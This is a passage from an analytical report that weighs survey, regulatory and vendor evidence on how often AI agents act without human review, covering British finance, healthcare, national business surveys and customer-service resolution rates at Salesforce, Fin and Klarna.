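Sponsors often hire an outside firm to do the interviews, which gives some protection against invented or badly recorded answers but much less against slanted questions. The Cloud Security Alliance discloses, for example, that the security company Zenity paid for a survey on agents and helped write its questionnaire. A sponsor can honestly get a higher figure by asking whether AI has taken over any decision than by asking whether it has taken over several. It can also choose which answers to combine,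 as Avanade's 54% illustrates.

### Sectors and functions

Gravitee is the only sponsor here with comparable oversight figures for several industries. Its *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* (2026) gives the share of agents that were unmonitored in December 2025.

| Industry | Agents unmonitored |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 50.1% |
| Telecommunications | 49.0% |
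| Financial services | 47.2% |
| Travel and transport | 46.0% |
| Healthcare | 42.4% |

The differences are too small to support a ranking. If each industry had about 100 respondents, and their answers typically differed from the average by 25 percentage points, chance could move each figure by about five points. The gap between manufacturing and healthcare would then be the only one too large to put down to chance, and it would barely qualify.

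People may still review an unmonitored agent's work. For example, a clerk might check every invoice an agent drafts, even if nobody in IT records what the agent does. A company can also restrict an agent tightly without monitoring it. This may explain how nearly half of agents in financial services could be unmonitored when only 2% of financial firms in the survey cited by the Bank of England's committee report agents with broad autonomy.

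The global survey by the consultancy McKinsey covers business functions instead. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, 12% of the survey's 1,719 respondents said their organisations were scaling agents in IT, meaning that they had moved beyond trials and were expanding deployment. The shares were 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. With a sample of this size, the top three figures each have a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so they are practically level, while manufacturing is clearly lower.

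Manufacturing is at the top of Gravitee's list and at the bottom of McKinsey's, but the two lists are compatible. Gravitee sorts agents by the company's industry, while McKinsey sorts them by the work they do. An agent that resets passwords at a car maker counts under manufacturing for Gravitee and under IT for McKinsey. Gravitee also measures monitoring, whereas McKinsey measures use. A sector with few agents could leave most of them unmonitored and still have few unmonitored agents.

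McKinsey's ranking also differs from Anthropic's API data, in which software engineering made up about half of all tool calls. A survey gives a company with a thousand coding agents the same weight as one with a single document-search agent if both say they are scaling.

Question wording affects even the results for coding. In McKinsey's report on the survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), about 20% of respondents say their organisations are scaling software coding agents, but only 10% report scaling agents in software engineering. Some companies may use coding agents mainly in their IT departments, and some respondents may not think of a coding tool as an agent unless the question mentions it.

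The remaining breakdowns cover only parts of companies. In Netskope's survey, 53% of respondents said agents have write access to collaboration tools, which lets them change shared content. The retail and security figures above come from surveys that each covered one field and asked different questions, so they can't complete a ranking of sectors. The surveys give no consistent ranking of sectors by unreviewed agent action because none of them measured it.

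### Repeated surveys

Surveys show growth best when they ask similar people the same question again, as McKinsey's does each year. In its clearest result, the share of respondents who reported scaling agents rose from 27% in 2025 to 40% in 2026 at organisations with revenue above $1 billion, but stayed at 22% at smaller ones. About 600 respondents came from large organisations in 2026, and the rise is far larger than chance would normally produce in a group of that size.

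Growth within individual functions is harder to see. In the previous survey, McKinsey (2025) found that no more than 10% of respondents were scaling agents in any function, so the 12% for IT in 2026 is a rise of at least two points, which is close to the margin of error. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, adds that the survey records what respondents report about their organisations rather than counting firms.

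Other repeated surveys point in the same direction:

| Survey | Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, large organisations | Scaling agents | 27% | 40% |
| Adecco, workers | Use AI agents at work | 64% | 74% |
| Accenture, employees | Regularly work with AI agents | 44% | 50% |
| Gravitee, US and UK firms | Estimated number of agents | 3.1 million | 7.2 million |

The Adecco figures, which cover a full year, come from *AI Delivers More Value when People are Involved in Work Redesign* (2026), a survey of 40,500 workers by the staffing company The Adecco Group. The consultancy Accenture compares its latest figure with one from July. *AI at Work* (2026), a survey by the consultancy BCG, found that the integration of agents into workflows had more than doubled since 2025.

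The reported increase is more trustworthy than the reported levels. The figure of 74% of workers using agents is far higher than OpenAI's data suggest, since fewer than a fifth of its active organisational users had recently used Codex. Many workers probably think of a chatbot when a survey mentions an AI agent. If that confusion stays constant, the increase could still be real. But companies now call more of their products agents, which would raise the figure even if nobody worked differently.

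Gravitee's two surveys can't show whether oversight is weakening, because the published measure changed from the share of agents with no human in the loop in June to the share not actively monitored or secured in December. Gravitee (2026) gives the December share as 47%, but CSO Online gives it as 53%. The two numbers add up to 100, so someone may have mistaken the monitored share for the unmonitored one. Nearly all the industry figures are below 50%, which fits 47% better.

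Salt's customer records provide a check that doesn't depend on opinion. ITPro reports that software related to MCP, the standard for connecting agents to tools, appeared in 16.7% of Salt's customers' systems in January 2026 and 22% in August. That share grew by a factor of 1.3, while the number of public MCP projects grew much faster. At least among this one security firm's customers, companies seem to be adopting these tools more slowly than developers are publishing them.

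Illumio's 70% is the only one of these figures that directly concerns a change in human approval. But it relies on respondents' memory and doesn't show how many actions lost their approval step. Repeating the survey with the same wording wouldn't show that either, because a company could answer yes each year after giving AI one more minor task.

### Comparisons within one survey

The surveys are most useful for comparing groups that answered the same question. In Avanade's survey, 28% of Indian managers said they have generative AI that completes defined processes without routine approval, against an average of 19% across all markets. The sponsor and the wording are the same for both groups, so neither can explain the gap. National differences in how people answer surveys might explain it, since 82% of the Indian managers also reported high or complete confidence in their company's use of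 AI.

Avanade could publish the same comparison for its seven industries, which would show where managers most often report unapproved work. Repeating the survey in 2027 would show where such reports are increasing. Other sponsors could learn more by asking about particular actions, for example: "Of the last ten refunds your agent issued, how many did a person see before the money moved?" A manager could check the records before answering, and a second question could ask how many refunds the agent issued that month.

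## Surveys by researchers and public authorities

Universities, central banks and statistical offices have less to gain from a striking result than vendors do. Their most informative survey covers British finance. In 2026, 2% of responding firms had agents with broad autonomy, but 46% had agents that carry out actions within predefined rules, probably often without review. National business surveys have much better samples, but they mostly measure whether a company uses AI at all, so they can't show how fast agents acting without review are spreading in any sector.

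### What the builders of agents report

For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, in a team led from the University of California, Berkeley, asked agent developers how their agents work. They interviewed the makers of 20 systems and collected 306 survey responses between April and November 2025. Their main results cover the 86 responses about systems in regular use or in a pilot.

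Respondents described each system's field in their own words, and a system could count under several fields. Of the 69 systems with an answer, 48% (about 33) were in technology, 44% (about 30) in finance and banking, and 42% (about 29) in corporate services, so the three fields are nearly equal. The labels also overlap, and the people who sorted the answers disagreed mainly about borderline cases, such as whether a system belonged under finance or corporate services.

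The high share for finance may partly reflect how the researchers recruited respondents. They advertised the survey at a summit and a meetup on agents, in an online course, and through their professional networks on LinkedIn, Discord and X. For the interviews, they started with contacts at large technology companies and then searched more widely. Four of the co-authors work at Intesa Sanpaolo, an Italian bank, so bankers may be more common in their networks than among people who work on agents generally. The sample includes no companies that forbid their engineers to discuss such systems.

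Pan and colleagues therefore present the results as qualitative evidence of how practitioners approach agents, and warn against treating them as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The study also covers only one period, so it gives no growth rates.

### Ten steps before a person steps in

The study's best-known finding on oversight is that 68% of deployed agents run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% for fewer than five. Sixty respondents answered this question, and even a random sample of that size would give the 68% figure a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

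A limit on steps restricts how long an agent works alone, but not what it does in that time. A shop's agent could look up an order, issue a refund and email the customer in three steps, then wait for a person to give it the next case. It would belong to the most tightly limited group, yet nobody would have reviewed the refund or the email. Another agent might read forty documents before proposing a refund for a clerk to approve, and so run much longer without taking any unreviewed action that matters to the customer.

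A ten-step limit isn't unusually tight, either. Claude Code averaged around ten actions per prompt in Anthropic's later study, although a "step" in one study may not match an "action" in the other.

Pan and colleagues report that 92.5% of the agents serve people instead of other software, which they write makes direct human oversight possible. An engineer who receives a suggested repair, for example, can decide whether to carry it out. But a customer who learns of a refund decision after the agent has made it is also a human user, so the figure doesn't measure human review. Employees were the main users of 52% of the systems, and outside customers were the main users of 40%. The interviews suggest that many of the outside users are experts who check the output before relying on it, but the survey figure doesn't distinguish them from ordinary consumers.

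A third figure, that 74% of teams rely on people to evaluate their agents, comes from only 31 answers. It covers tests during development as well as checks on live work, so it doesn't measure how much of the agents' live work people review.

The interviews are better evidence of what people check. Sixteen of the 20 systems follow a sequence of tasks their makers set in advance. Six teams give their agents read-only access. One of these agents investigates failures in live computer systems and writes a report, and engineers decide how to respond. Such an agent may be highly automated, but it takes no unreviewed action that changes the system.

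Only one of the 20 agents explores freely. It updates old code to work with a newer version of software it depends on. It works in an isolated copy, and its changes go into the main code once they pass automated checks. If no engineer also reads them, the study's freest agent is making unreviewed changes. Pan and colleagues note that coding is a rare field in which software can quickly check an agent's work, by compiling and testing it. Companies therefore have a reason to drop human review of code earlier than human review of, say, insurance decisions, where mistakes may surface only through financial losses or delays for patients.

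All of this describes 2025, before Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code. Pan and colleagues are now working on direct audits of deployed systems, which could show something a builder may not know: whether the people who are supposed to check an agent's work do so.

### How autonomous agents are in British finance

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the source of the finding that 2% of British financial firms have agents with broad autonomy. The Bank ran the survey jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat customers and markets. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 answered the full set of questions, including those on agents. Among the firms that answered in full, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?*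 (2026) gives the results by level of autonomy.

| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms | Approximate number of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Support decisions | 80% | 84 |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% | 48 |
| Act with conditional autonomy, needing approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 |
| Start and carry out actions with limited human involvement at the time | 2% | 2 |

The second and third rows matter more for unreviewed action than the last row, which news reports concentrated on. An action can follow a predefined rule, such as a cap on refunds, and still be unreviewed. An agent that needs approval for certain actions presumably takes others without it. Because a firm can appear in several rows, the share of firms with agents in at least one of the last three is between 46% and 70%.

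That range is close to the 54–59% of managers in Avanade's survey who reported AI acting without routine review, so the regulators' 2% and the vendors' much higher figures conflict less than they seem to. But the survey doesn't establish that rule-bound actions are unreviewed, since a firm's rules might require a person to approve each action.

Office productivity and coding agents were the most common types, so most of this activity probably has little to do with trading. No more than 9% of firms used agents, or planned to within a year, for any one of the most sensitive activities, such as executing trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese account of a *Financial Times* report. The agents that traded cryptocurrency through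 Anthropic's API therefore probably belonged to a different kind of user, if their trades were real.

Customer communication is the area where British financial firms expect a clear increase. Agents handled automated communications at 16% of firms, and the share would reach 34% if every firm that planned to adopt them in the coming year did so. That would roughly double the number of firms, though not necessarily the number of messages.

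Businesses' plans are an uncertain guide to their later use of AI. In 2023, US businesses expected the share of firms using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to a TechInformed article on research by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. Their forecast at the end of 2025 was much more accurate. Just over 20% expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% did.

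### Who answered the regulators

The law firm Burges Salmon (2026) noted in July, while the survey was open, that participation was voluntary. Firms with an active AI programme may have been more willing to fill in the long questionnaire. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports the regulators' caution that the results describe the participating firms, not the whole sector.

Two firms out of 105 is also too few for a precise estimate. Even if the sample were random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%.

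A count of firms also doesn't measure how much each one uses AI, so the 46% figure could stay the same even if unreviewed actions multiplied at the ten largest respondents. Those ten had 43% of all the AI systems that firms reported, and 62% of those that firms considered most important, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

### Why the two 2% figures aren't comparable

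The previous survey, in 2024, also gave a figure of 2% for the highest level of autonomy. A comparison with the 2024 results, as reported by the technology news site The Stack, shows that the regulators measured different things in the two surveys, so the matching figures aren't evidence that nothing changed over the two years.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the percentages count | Uses of AI | Firms |
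| Technology | All AI | AI agents |
| Highest level of autonomy | 2% | 2% |
| Partial autonomy, with people involved in some decisions | about 13% | 22% |

The 13% is a calculation from The Stack's figures: 55% of uses involved some automated decision-making, and 24% of those were semi-autonomous.

The share of AI uses that are fully autonomous can differ greatly from the share of firms that have one. If 100 firms each had 20 uses of AI and 2% of those uses were fully autonomous, the 40 autonomous uses could be spread across as many as 40 firms or as few as two. The share of firms with a fully autonomous use could therefore be anywhere from 2% to 40%. The 2024 figures also include older systems that aren't agents but may make decisions without human review, such as models that score card payments for fraud.

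The share of responding firms that use AI rose from 58% in 2022 to 75% in 2024, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), and to 86% in 2026. But the regulators warn against comparing these figures directly, because they changed both the questions and the group of firms that responded.

The figures for agents are a baseline. If the regulators ask the same question again, they could measure whether firms are moving from decision support to rule-bound action. But at the current pace the next results would come out in 2028, and use of agents can grow quickly between surveys. OpenAI launched Codex after the 2024 survey, and it had more than five million weekly users by the time of the following survey.

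Other surveys of finance don't fill the gap, because they disagree even on how many firms have agents. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* cites a figure of 52% from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, whose *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* drew on 628 financial institutions, AI vendors and regulators across 151 jurisdictions. HK01's *GenAI港金融機構應用比例激增至90% 金融學院：監管培訓為關鍵* reports that only 13% of Hong Kong's financial institutions had adopted agents and 56% planned to, based on a survey from January to July 2026. Hong Kong's banks may be more cautious than Britain's, but the sixfold difference from the regulators' 80% probably also reflects different samples and definitions of an agent.

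Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor, said in the speech that Banking Exchange covered that relying on a human in the loop for everything agents do is unlikely to be realistic. Legal 500 reports that the FCA has confirmed its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. Incident reports may give regulators evidence about unreviewed actions sooner than a survey every two years, but only about actions that went badly wrong or nearly did.

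### Decisions without a clinician

There is much less evidence about healthcare. Pan and colleagues interviewed the makers of one agent, which helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for treatment. The agent looks up the patient's coverage, checks whether the treatment is medically necessary, and identifies risks, always in that order. It completes each task on its own but cannot change the overall plan.

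A second AI model gives each of the agent's responses a confidence score. Experts receive the responses with low scores, plus a random sample of those with high scores. This finds errors efficiently, but the experts never see most of the high-scoring responses unless the sample is large. The nurses who use the agent can also check its work before an application goes to the insurer. Whether an application is unreviewed therefore depends on how carefully the nurse reads it, which the study didn't measure.

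In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which screens photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the image. IDx-DR isn't an agent in the sense used here, because it has no tools to act on its result. But its authorisation shows that a regulator can approve unreviewed decisions when the task is narrow enough to test in advance. Authorisations apply to products, so a list of them would not show how many patients each product screens or how fast that number is growing.

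### AI use across the whole economy

Statistical offices can reach companies that would not attend a summit on agents or answer a vendor's questionnaire. The US Census Bureau surveys a nationally representative sample of businesses every two weeks. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives these shares for the period that ended on 3 May 2026.

| Sector | Use AI | Expect to use it within six months |
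|---|---|---|
| Information | 39.7% | about 42% |
| Finance and insurance | 33.9% | about 39% |
| Retail | about 14% | about 17% |
| All businesses | 19.8% | 20–23% |

The range in the last row covers the whole period since December. "Information" includes software companies, publishers and telecommunications.

In the Census Bureau's representative sample, about a third of US finance businesses use AI, compared with 86% of the firms that answered the British regulators. Country and question wording may explain some of the difference, but the mix of firms sampled probably explains more. Most businesses are small, and the Census Bureau's figures give a two-person insurance office the same weight as a global bank.

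Larger firms are more likely to use AI. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed a supplement to the survey that ran from November 2025 to January 2026. They found that 18% of firms, accounting for 32% of employment, used AI. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50–60% used it. Surveys that reach only large companies can therefore report far higher adoption and still be accurate.

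Ramp, which sells company payment cards and spending software, finds from its own spending data that 46.6% of businesses pay for AI. Its *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* attributes part of the difference between this figure and the Census Bureau's lower one to the bureau's old question. Ramp's customers aren't a representative sample, but its criticism of the question was reasonable. Until November 2025 the bureau asked whether businesses used AI "in producing goods or services", so a plumber who used a chatbot to write emails could fairly answer no. The bureau now asks about use in any business function.

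The change in wording makes growth across that date very hard to measure. About 9% of firms used AI in mid-2025, judging by the Federal Reserve's (2026) statement that adoption by the end of June matched firms' earlier plans. By the winter the share was 18%. Some of that increase may be real, but the new wording would have raised the figure even if no firm had changed its use of AI.

### What a yes-or-no question misses

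Of the 15 business functions in the supplement, AI-using firms most often used AI in sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Like McKinsey's ranking, this one differs from Anthropic's API data partly because it counts firms rather than actions, so a bakery that asks a chatbot for an advertising slogan once a fortnight counts as using AI in marketing.

The supplement's closest question to agent use is whether AI augments or replaces people's tasks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 66% of AI-using firms only augment tasks. The other 34% are about 6% of all firms, which is a rough upper limit on the share that report using AI to take over tasks. Like Anthropic's automation shares, these figures don't show whether anyone reviews the result.

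The survey's two main questions cover current and expected use of AI, and neither mentions agents or human approval. The British equivalent is the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), which has a section on human input or oversight. It reports on 3,503 telephone interviews with a representative sample of businesses between January and April. This is the second wave of a survey that began in 2025, so the government can compare answers over time. But it covers AI of every kind, so answers about oversight may describe chatbots rather than agents.

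General questions about AI use also miss growth inside companies that already use it. The Census Bureau found no significant change in the share of information businesses using AI between December 2025 and May 2026, but the number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold over nearly the same months. A software company that used a chatbot in December and ran fifty unsupervised agents in May would have answered yes both times.

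## Customer service vendors' claims of cases closed without staff

National surveys don't measure how often agents act without staff, but companies that sell customer service agents advertise it. Salesforce, which makes business software, says its agent has resolved 70% of 4.3 million inquiries on its own help site. Fin, an agent it bought in September 2026, resolves 76% on average. These figures are good evidence that agents answer millions of customers a week without an employee reading the replies first, but much weaker evidence that the agents solved the customers' problems. They also yield few usable growth rates because the companies keep changing what they count.

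### From first message to closure

Intercom's *Autonomous Resolution* describes the usual steps. The agent works out what the customer wants, gathers evidence, checks the company's policy, takes any action needed in the company's systems, and confirms the result with the customer. For the broken $40 kettle, the agent pays the refund before any employee has looked at the case. Intercom recommends fixed limits, a record of actions and testing before launch. Intercom renamed itself Fin, after its product, in March 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Salesforce to acquire customer service automation startup Fin for $3.6B*, 2026).

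Many customer service conversations need only an answer. Salesforce sells a ready-made Help Agent that can answer questions and manage support cases from the start, but companies have to add order changes, appointments and account management themselves. A wrong answer can also cost a customer money as soon as the customer acts on it.

The agent passes a conversation to staff if it can't answer, if the customer asks for a person or seems frustrated, or if a company rule requires it. On Salesforce's own help site, the agent then opens a case, starts a live chat or books an appointment, and forwards the conversation so far, according to the company's *Help Agent*. The employee can correct a bad answer only after the customer has read it.

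Intercom also lets companies write procedures that always end with a handover to a person. Fin could collect photographs of a customer's kettle, for example, and leave the refund to a clerk. Intercom charges $0.99 for such a handover, the same as for a case Fin closes alone, but doesn't call it a resolution.

### What counts as a resolution

Vendors' definitions differ most over customers who leave without saying whether the answer helped. Intercom publishes its rules in its billing documentation, and Zendesk publishes its rule in *About automated resolutions for AI agents*. For *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*, Martin obtained Salesforce's billing rules from Salesforce executive Prasad Raje. Salesforce describes a simpler measure for its own help site.

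| Measure | What counts as resolved | A customer who leaves silently |
|---|---|---|
| Fin | The customer confirms that the answer helped, or leaves without asking for more | Counts, unless Fin's last message was a question |
| Salesforce, billing | At least two turns, no negative final feedback, and either no handover or positive feedback | Counts after two hours in a chat or ten minutes on a call |
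| Salesforce, own help site | The conversation ends without a handover | Counts, if the customer had asked something |
| Zendesk | No handover, and a language model confirms the resolution | Depends on the model's verdict |

Salesforce promised in its launch announcement that a company pays nothing if a customer "walks away unhappy". Under the rules Raje gave Martin, the company avoids the charge only if the customer leaves negative feedback or asks for a person. When Martin asked about someone who closes the tab and goes to a competitor, Raje replied that Salesforce can't see why a customer leaves.

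Counting abandoned chats and repeat contacts as closed cases can greatly inflate the headline rate. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 chats and 600 end without a handover to staff. If the customer gave up in 150 of those and later phoned about the same problem in another 100, excluding them lowers the rate from 60% to 35%.

| Chats counted as resolved | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All that ended without a handover | 600 | 60% |
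| Leaving out customers who gave up | 450 | 45% |
| Also leaving out customers who telephoned | 350 | 35% |

A vendor could report 60% under either Fin's or Salesforce's rules, provided the 150 had received an answer and left no complaint. Intercom deducts a resolution if the customer returns to the same conversation, but not if the customer telephones, because a call is a separate contact. Salesforce considers only what happens within the session. At $2 per resolution, the shop would pay Salesforce $1,200 for 350 solved problems, or about $3.43 each.

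A vendor can raise the rate further by leaving out customers who immediately ask for a person. Salesforce began tracking these customers separately on its help site after its first year.

The technology analyst firm Info-Tech Research Group therefore advises buyers to define "resolution" themselves before signing, and to measure repeat contacts and later correction work. These measurements would reveal the 100 telephone calls in the example. Customers who gave up are harder to find because they leave no further record.

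Even a perfectly measured resolution rate doesn't show how often an agent acts without review. If the agent answers first in all 1,000 chats, every customer receives at least one reply that no employee has checked, including the 400 who later reach a person. Refunds have to be counted separately. If the agent issued refunds in 120 of the 600 chats it closed and in 30 of the 400 it handed over, it issued 150 refunds without review. That number can't be estimated from a resolution rate, whether 60% or 35%.

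### Salesforce's help site

Salesforce put its agent on its help site in October 2024 and has published running totals since. The April 2025 figures in the table come from Salesforce, the July rate from ITWeb, and the January figures from Salesforce (2026).

| Date | Conversations since launch | Resolution rate |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | over 500,000 | 84% |
| July 2025 | over 1 million | 85% |
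| January 2026 | 2.6 million | 63% |
| June 2026 | 4.3 million | 70% |

The differences between the totals imply roughly 42,000 conversations a week in spring 2025, 57,000 in the second half of that year and 74,000 in the first half of 2026. Weekly volume therefore grew by a factor of about 1.8 in roughly a year. But the totals may not all count the same thing. Salesforce also says the agent answered more than 3 million "support requests" in its first year, which is more than the 2.6 million conversations it reported some months later. *Salesforce's AI Agents Are Now Outworking Its Human Support Teams* (Fisher, 2026) gives a total of 4 million for May that includes a telephone line.

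The resolution rate is harder to interpret because it fell by 22 percentage points between July and January, and the January announcement doesn't mention the earlier figure. The agent may have received harder questions, or Salesforce may have made it easier to reach a person or changed how it counts. The 2025 figures are also inconsistent. ITWeb reports that 5% of cases went to staff, which, with 85% resolved, leaves 10% neither resolved nor handed over. CX Today's *Salesforce Resolves 85% of Its Customer Queries with Agentforce* reports Salesforce's technology chief, Parker Harris, as saying that the remaining 15% all went to staff.

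CX Today's *Why Salesforce Agentforce Contact Center Just Changed the Automation Scorecard* notes that Salesforce states no period for the 70% and has had no independent audit. If the 63% and the 70% both covered everything since launch, the agent would have had to resolve about 81% of conversations between January and June. That would already exceed Salesforce's 80% target for the end of 2026, so at least one of the two rates probably covers only recent months.

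Bernard Slowey, who led the project at Salesforce, told VentureBeat that his team could read all of the roughly 126 conversations in the first week. By the time of the interview, there were 45,000 a week. Salesforce has since doubled the team that evaluates the quality of the agent's answers, but volume had already grown more than 350-fold. Like the Friday sample of refunds, these checks happen after the agent has acted, which is too late to count as review.

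### Whether staff had less to do

Salesforce reports that its agent resolved 74% of its 3 million requests in the first year, while the number of support cases fell by 5% and was 12% below forecast. If the agent closed cases that employees would otherwise have handled, their caseload should have fallen by about as many cases as the agent resolved.

By a rough calculation, little of the agent's work replaced work by staff. In a podcast reported in ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support*, Benioff said that AI and people had each handled about 1.5 million conversations. If the human total was 12% lower than it would have been without the agent, staff handled about 200,000 fewer conversations. At a resolution rate of 85%, the agent resolved nearly 1.3 million, so only about one in six of those replaced a conversation with an employee. With the 5%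 decline instead, it would be one in sixteen. Without the agent, the other customers would presumably have searched the help pages or gone without an answer. These ratios are approximate because conversations and cases aren't the same thing.

Benioff said in the same podcast that he had cut support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000, a 44% reduction. *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps* (Mitchell, 2025) reports the company's reply that it had moved hundreds of them to other jobs, and in January Salesforce attributed the decline to redeployment and people leaving. A 5% fall in cases can't explain a 44% fall in staff. The remaining employees may work faster because the agent collects the details first, or Salesforce may simply have wanted to spend less. Headcount is therefore weak evidence of how many cases the agent closes.

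Fisher reports that by May 2026 AI had handled twice as many inquiries as people. If both comparisons start at launch, AI handled 2.5 million more conversations after Benioff's podcast, while people handled only about 500,000 more. That would be a real shift of work from staff to the agent, much larger than in the first year. But the comparisons may cover different periods, and confirming the shift would require Salesforce's figures for cases.

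### Fin

SiliconANGLE reported in June 2026 that Fin says it resolves more than 2 million incidents a week for about 12,000 organisations, including Anthropic. That is about 27 times the weekly volume of Salesforce's help site. Counts of Fin's customers vary. Salesforce (2026) gives more than 30,000 companies, while Intercom counted 7,000 teams using Fin around March. The largest number probably includes companies that buy Intercom's other software.

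Intercom put Fin's average resolution rate at 67% around March and said it had risen every month, by about one percentage point according to its chart. Salesforce put the rate at 76% in September. At one point a month it would have reached only about 73%, so either Fin improved faster over the summer or the two averages were calculated differently. Intercom broadened its definition of success in the spring to include outcomes such as planned handovers, but says in its documentation that this doesn't affect the resolution rate.

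The published average counts both customers who confirmed that Fin had helped and those who left without confirming it. Intercom shows each client the two rates separately, so it could publish both averages. One client reported on Intercom's forum that confirmed resolutions had risen from 15% to almost 30% after a change of settings. One company's figures are not enough for an estimate, but they show that customers who leave without confirming can account for much of a headline rate.

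Some resolutions also involve staff. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, posted on the same forum, bosbeest complained that his team would see a wrong answer and correct it before the customer could ask for a person, and that Intercom still counted the conversation as an assumed resolution. Intercom's documentation confirms that a conversation counts if a colleague joins after Fin has answered and the customer hasn't asked for more help. Fin's original answer went out without human review in these cases, but staff helped close them.

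Two million customers a week is a large number for an AI to answer without prior review, even if only half of them were satisfied. The figure doesn't measure how many refunds or account changes Fin made, and it can't be used to calculate a growth rate without a comparable earlier total.

### Klarna's assistant and its partial return to people

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, uses an AI assistant to serve its own customers. In a February 2024 announcement, reprinted in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, Klarna said the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month. By its account, these made up two thirds of its customer service chats and equalled the work of 700 full-time agents.

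Neither figure is a resolution rate, because a conversation the assistant handles may still end up with a human agent, and the 700 figure is an estimate of labour. The same announcement reports 25% fewer repeat inquiries. That is better evidence that the assistant solved problems, because it accounts for customers who have to come back, whom Fin's and Salesforce's headline rates mostly miss.

Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told CBS News that its human customer service agents worked for outside contractors and that Klarna now needed a little over 2,000 of them instead of 3,000. Klarna therefore didn't dismiss 700 of its own employees, although Salesforce said in its January 2026 announcement that Klarna replaced 700 employees in 2023 and then changed its mind.

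Klarna changed its plan for how far to automate customer service. In mid-2025 Siemiatkowski said that people would serve VIP customers while AI handled the easy questions, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. Sacra also describes a trial in which agents recruited from Klarna's customers log in when demand is high. Kate Leggett, an analyst at Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive (2025) that Klarna had "overpivoted" to AI.

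Klarna kept using the assistant throughout. In November 2025 Siemiatkowski said it was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million. According to Customer Experience Dive, Klarna had also reported that customer service cost $0.19 per transaction in early 2025, down from $0.32 two years earlier. Part of that drop may be unrelated to the assistant, since the comparison begins about a year before its launch.

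The rise from 700 to 853 is only 22% in 21 months. Observer's *Klarna’s First Public Earnings Report* (2025) says the value of purchases made through Klarna grew by 23% in the year to the third quarter of 2025 alone. If customers' questions grew as fast as purchases, the assistant's share of the work may not have risen, and could have fallen. Klarna (2026) reports 7% more active consumers in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, so the number of unreviewed replies may still be growing with the business.

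### Growth across companies

Salesforce's help site and Klarna's assistant are among the oldest large deployments, and both have grown slowly by the standards of this field. Faster growth would have to come from companies that are just starting. In a Salesforce survey cited in CX Network's *Salesforce launches pay-per-resolution agent*, the share of customer service organisations using AI agents rose from 39% in 2025 to 66% in 2026, which suggests that many companies are starting. However, Salesforce sells such agents, and its survey, like most surveys of AI use, has no figure for how many cases the agents handle.

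Salesforce's usage data show steeper growth. Customer Experience Dive (2026) reports that the average number of agents per organisation nearly tripled between February 2025 and April 2026, and that actions per account grew by 31% a month over 15 months, or about 57-fold in total. That growth probably started from a very low level, and it covers all the work that Salesforce's customers give to agents, including sales and internal tasks, so it isn't a growth rate for customer service. Anthropic's API data don't provide one either.

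Salesforce's own sales outreach is still small compared with its customer service. In January it said an agent had contacted tens of thousands of potential customers and booked hundreds of meetings, against 2.6 million support conversations. This agent contacts people itself, which goes further than the email drafts in Anthropic's logs, though Salesforce didn't say in the announcement whether staff approve the messages.

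Some companies are keeping more staff than they had intended. March (2025), in *Salesforce Undergoes Mass Reskilling, Fills Over Half of New Roles*, cites a prediction by the research firm Gartner that half of organisations will abandon AI-driven plans to cut their service workforce. That wouldn't necessarily slow the growth of unreviewed replies. Klarna brought people back and still reported that its assistant was doing more work, and Salesforce's agent mostly answered questions that would never have reached an employee.

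Salesforce (2026) announced on 2 December that its agents had delivered 7.2 billion "Agentic Work Units" in the quarter to October, nearly half of the 15.2 billion delivered since it began counting. The quarterly figure is the newest company-wide total but also the least comparable, because it now includes two newly added agents, Fin and Qualified. Some of the increase is therefore work that those products were already doing under other owners. Salesforce could show how much by publishing the quarterly figure without them, with customer service listed separately.
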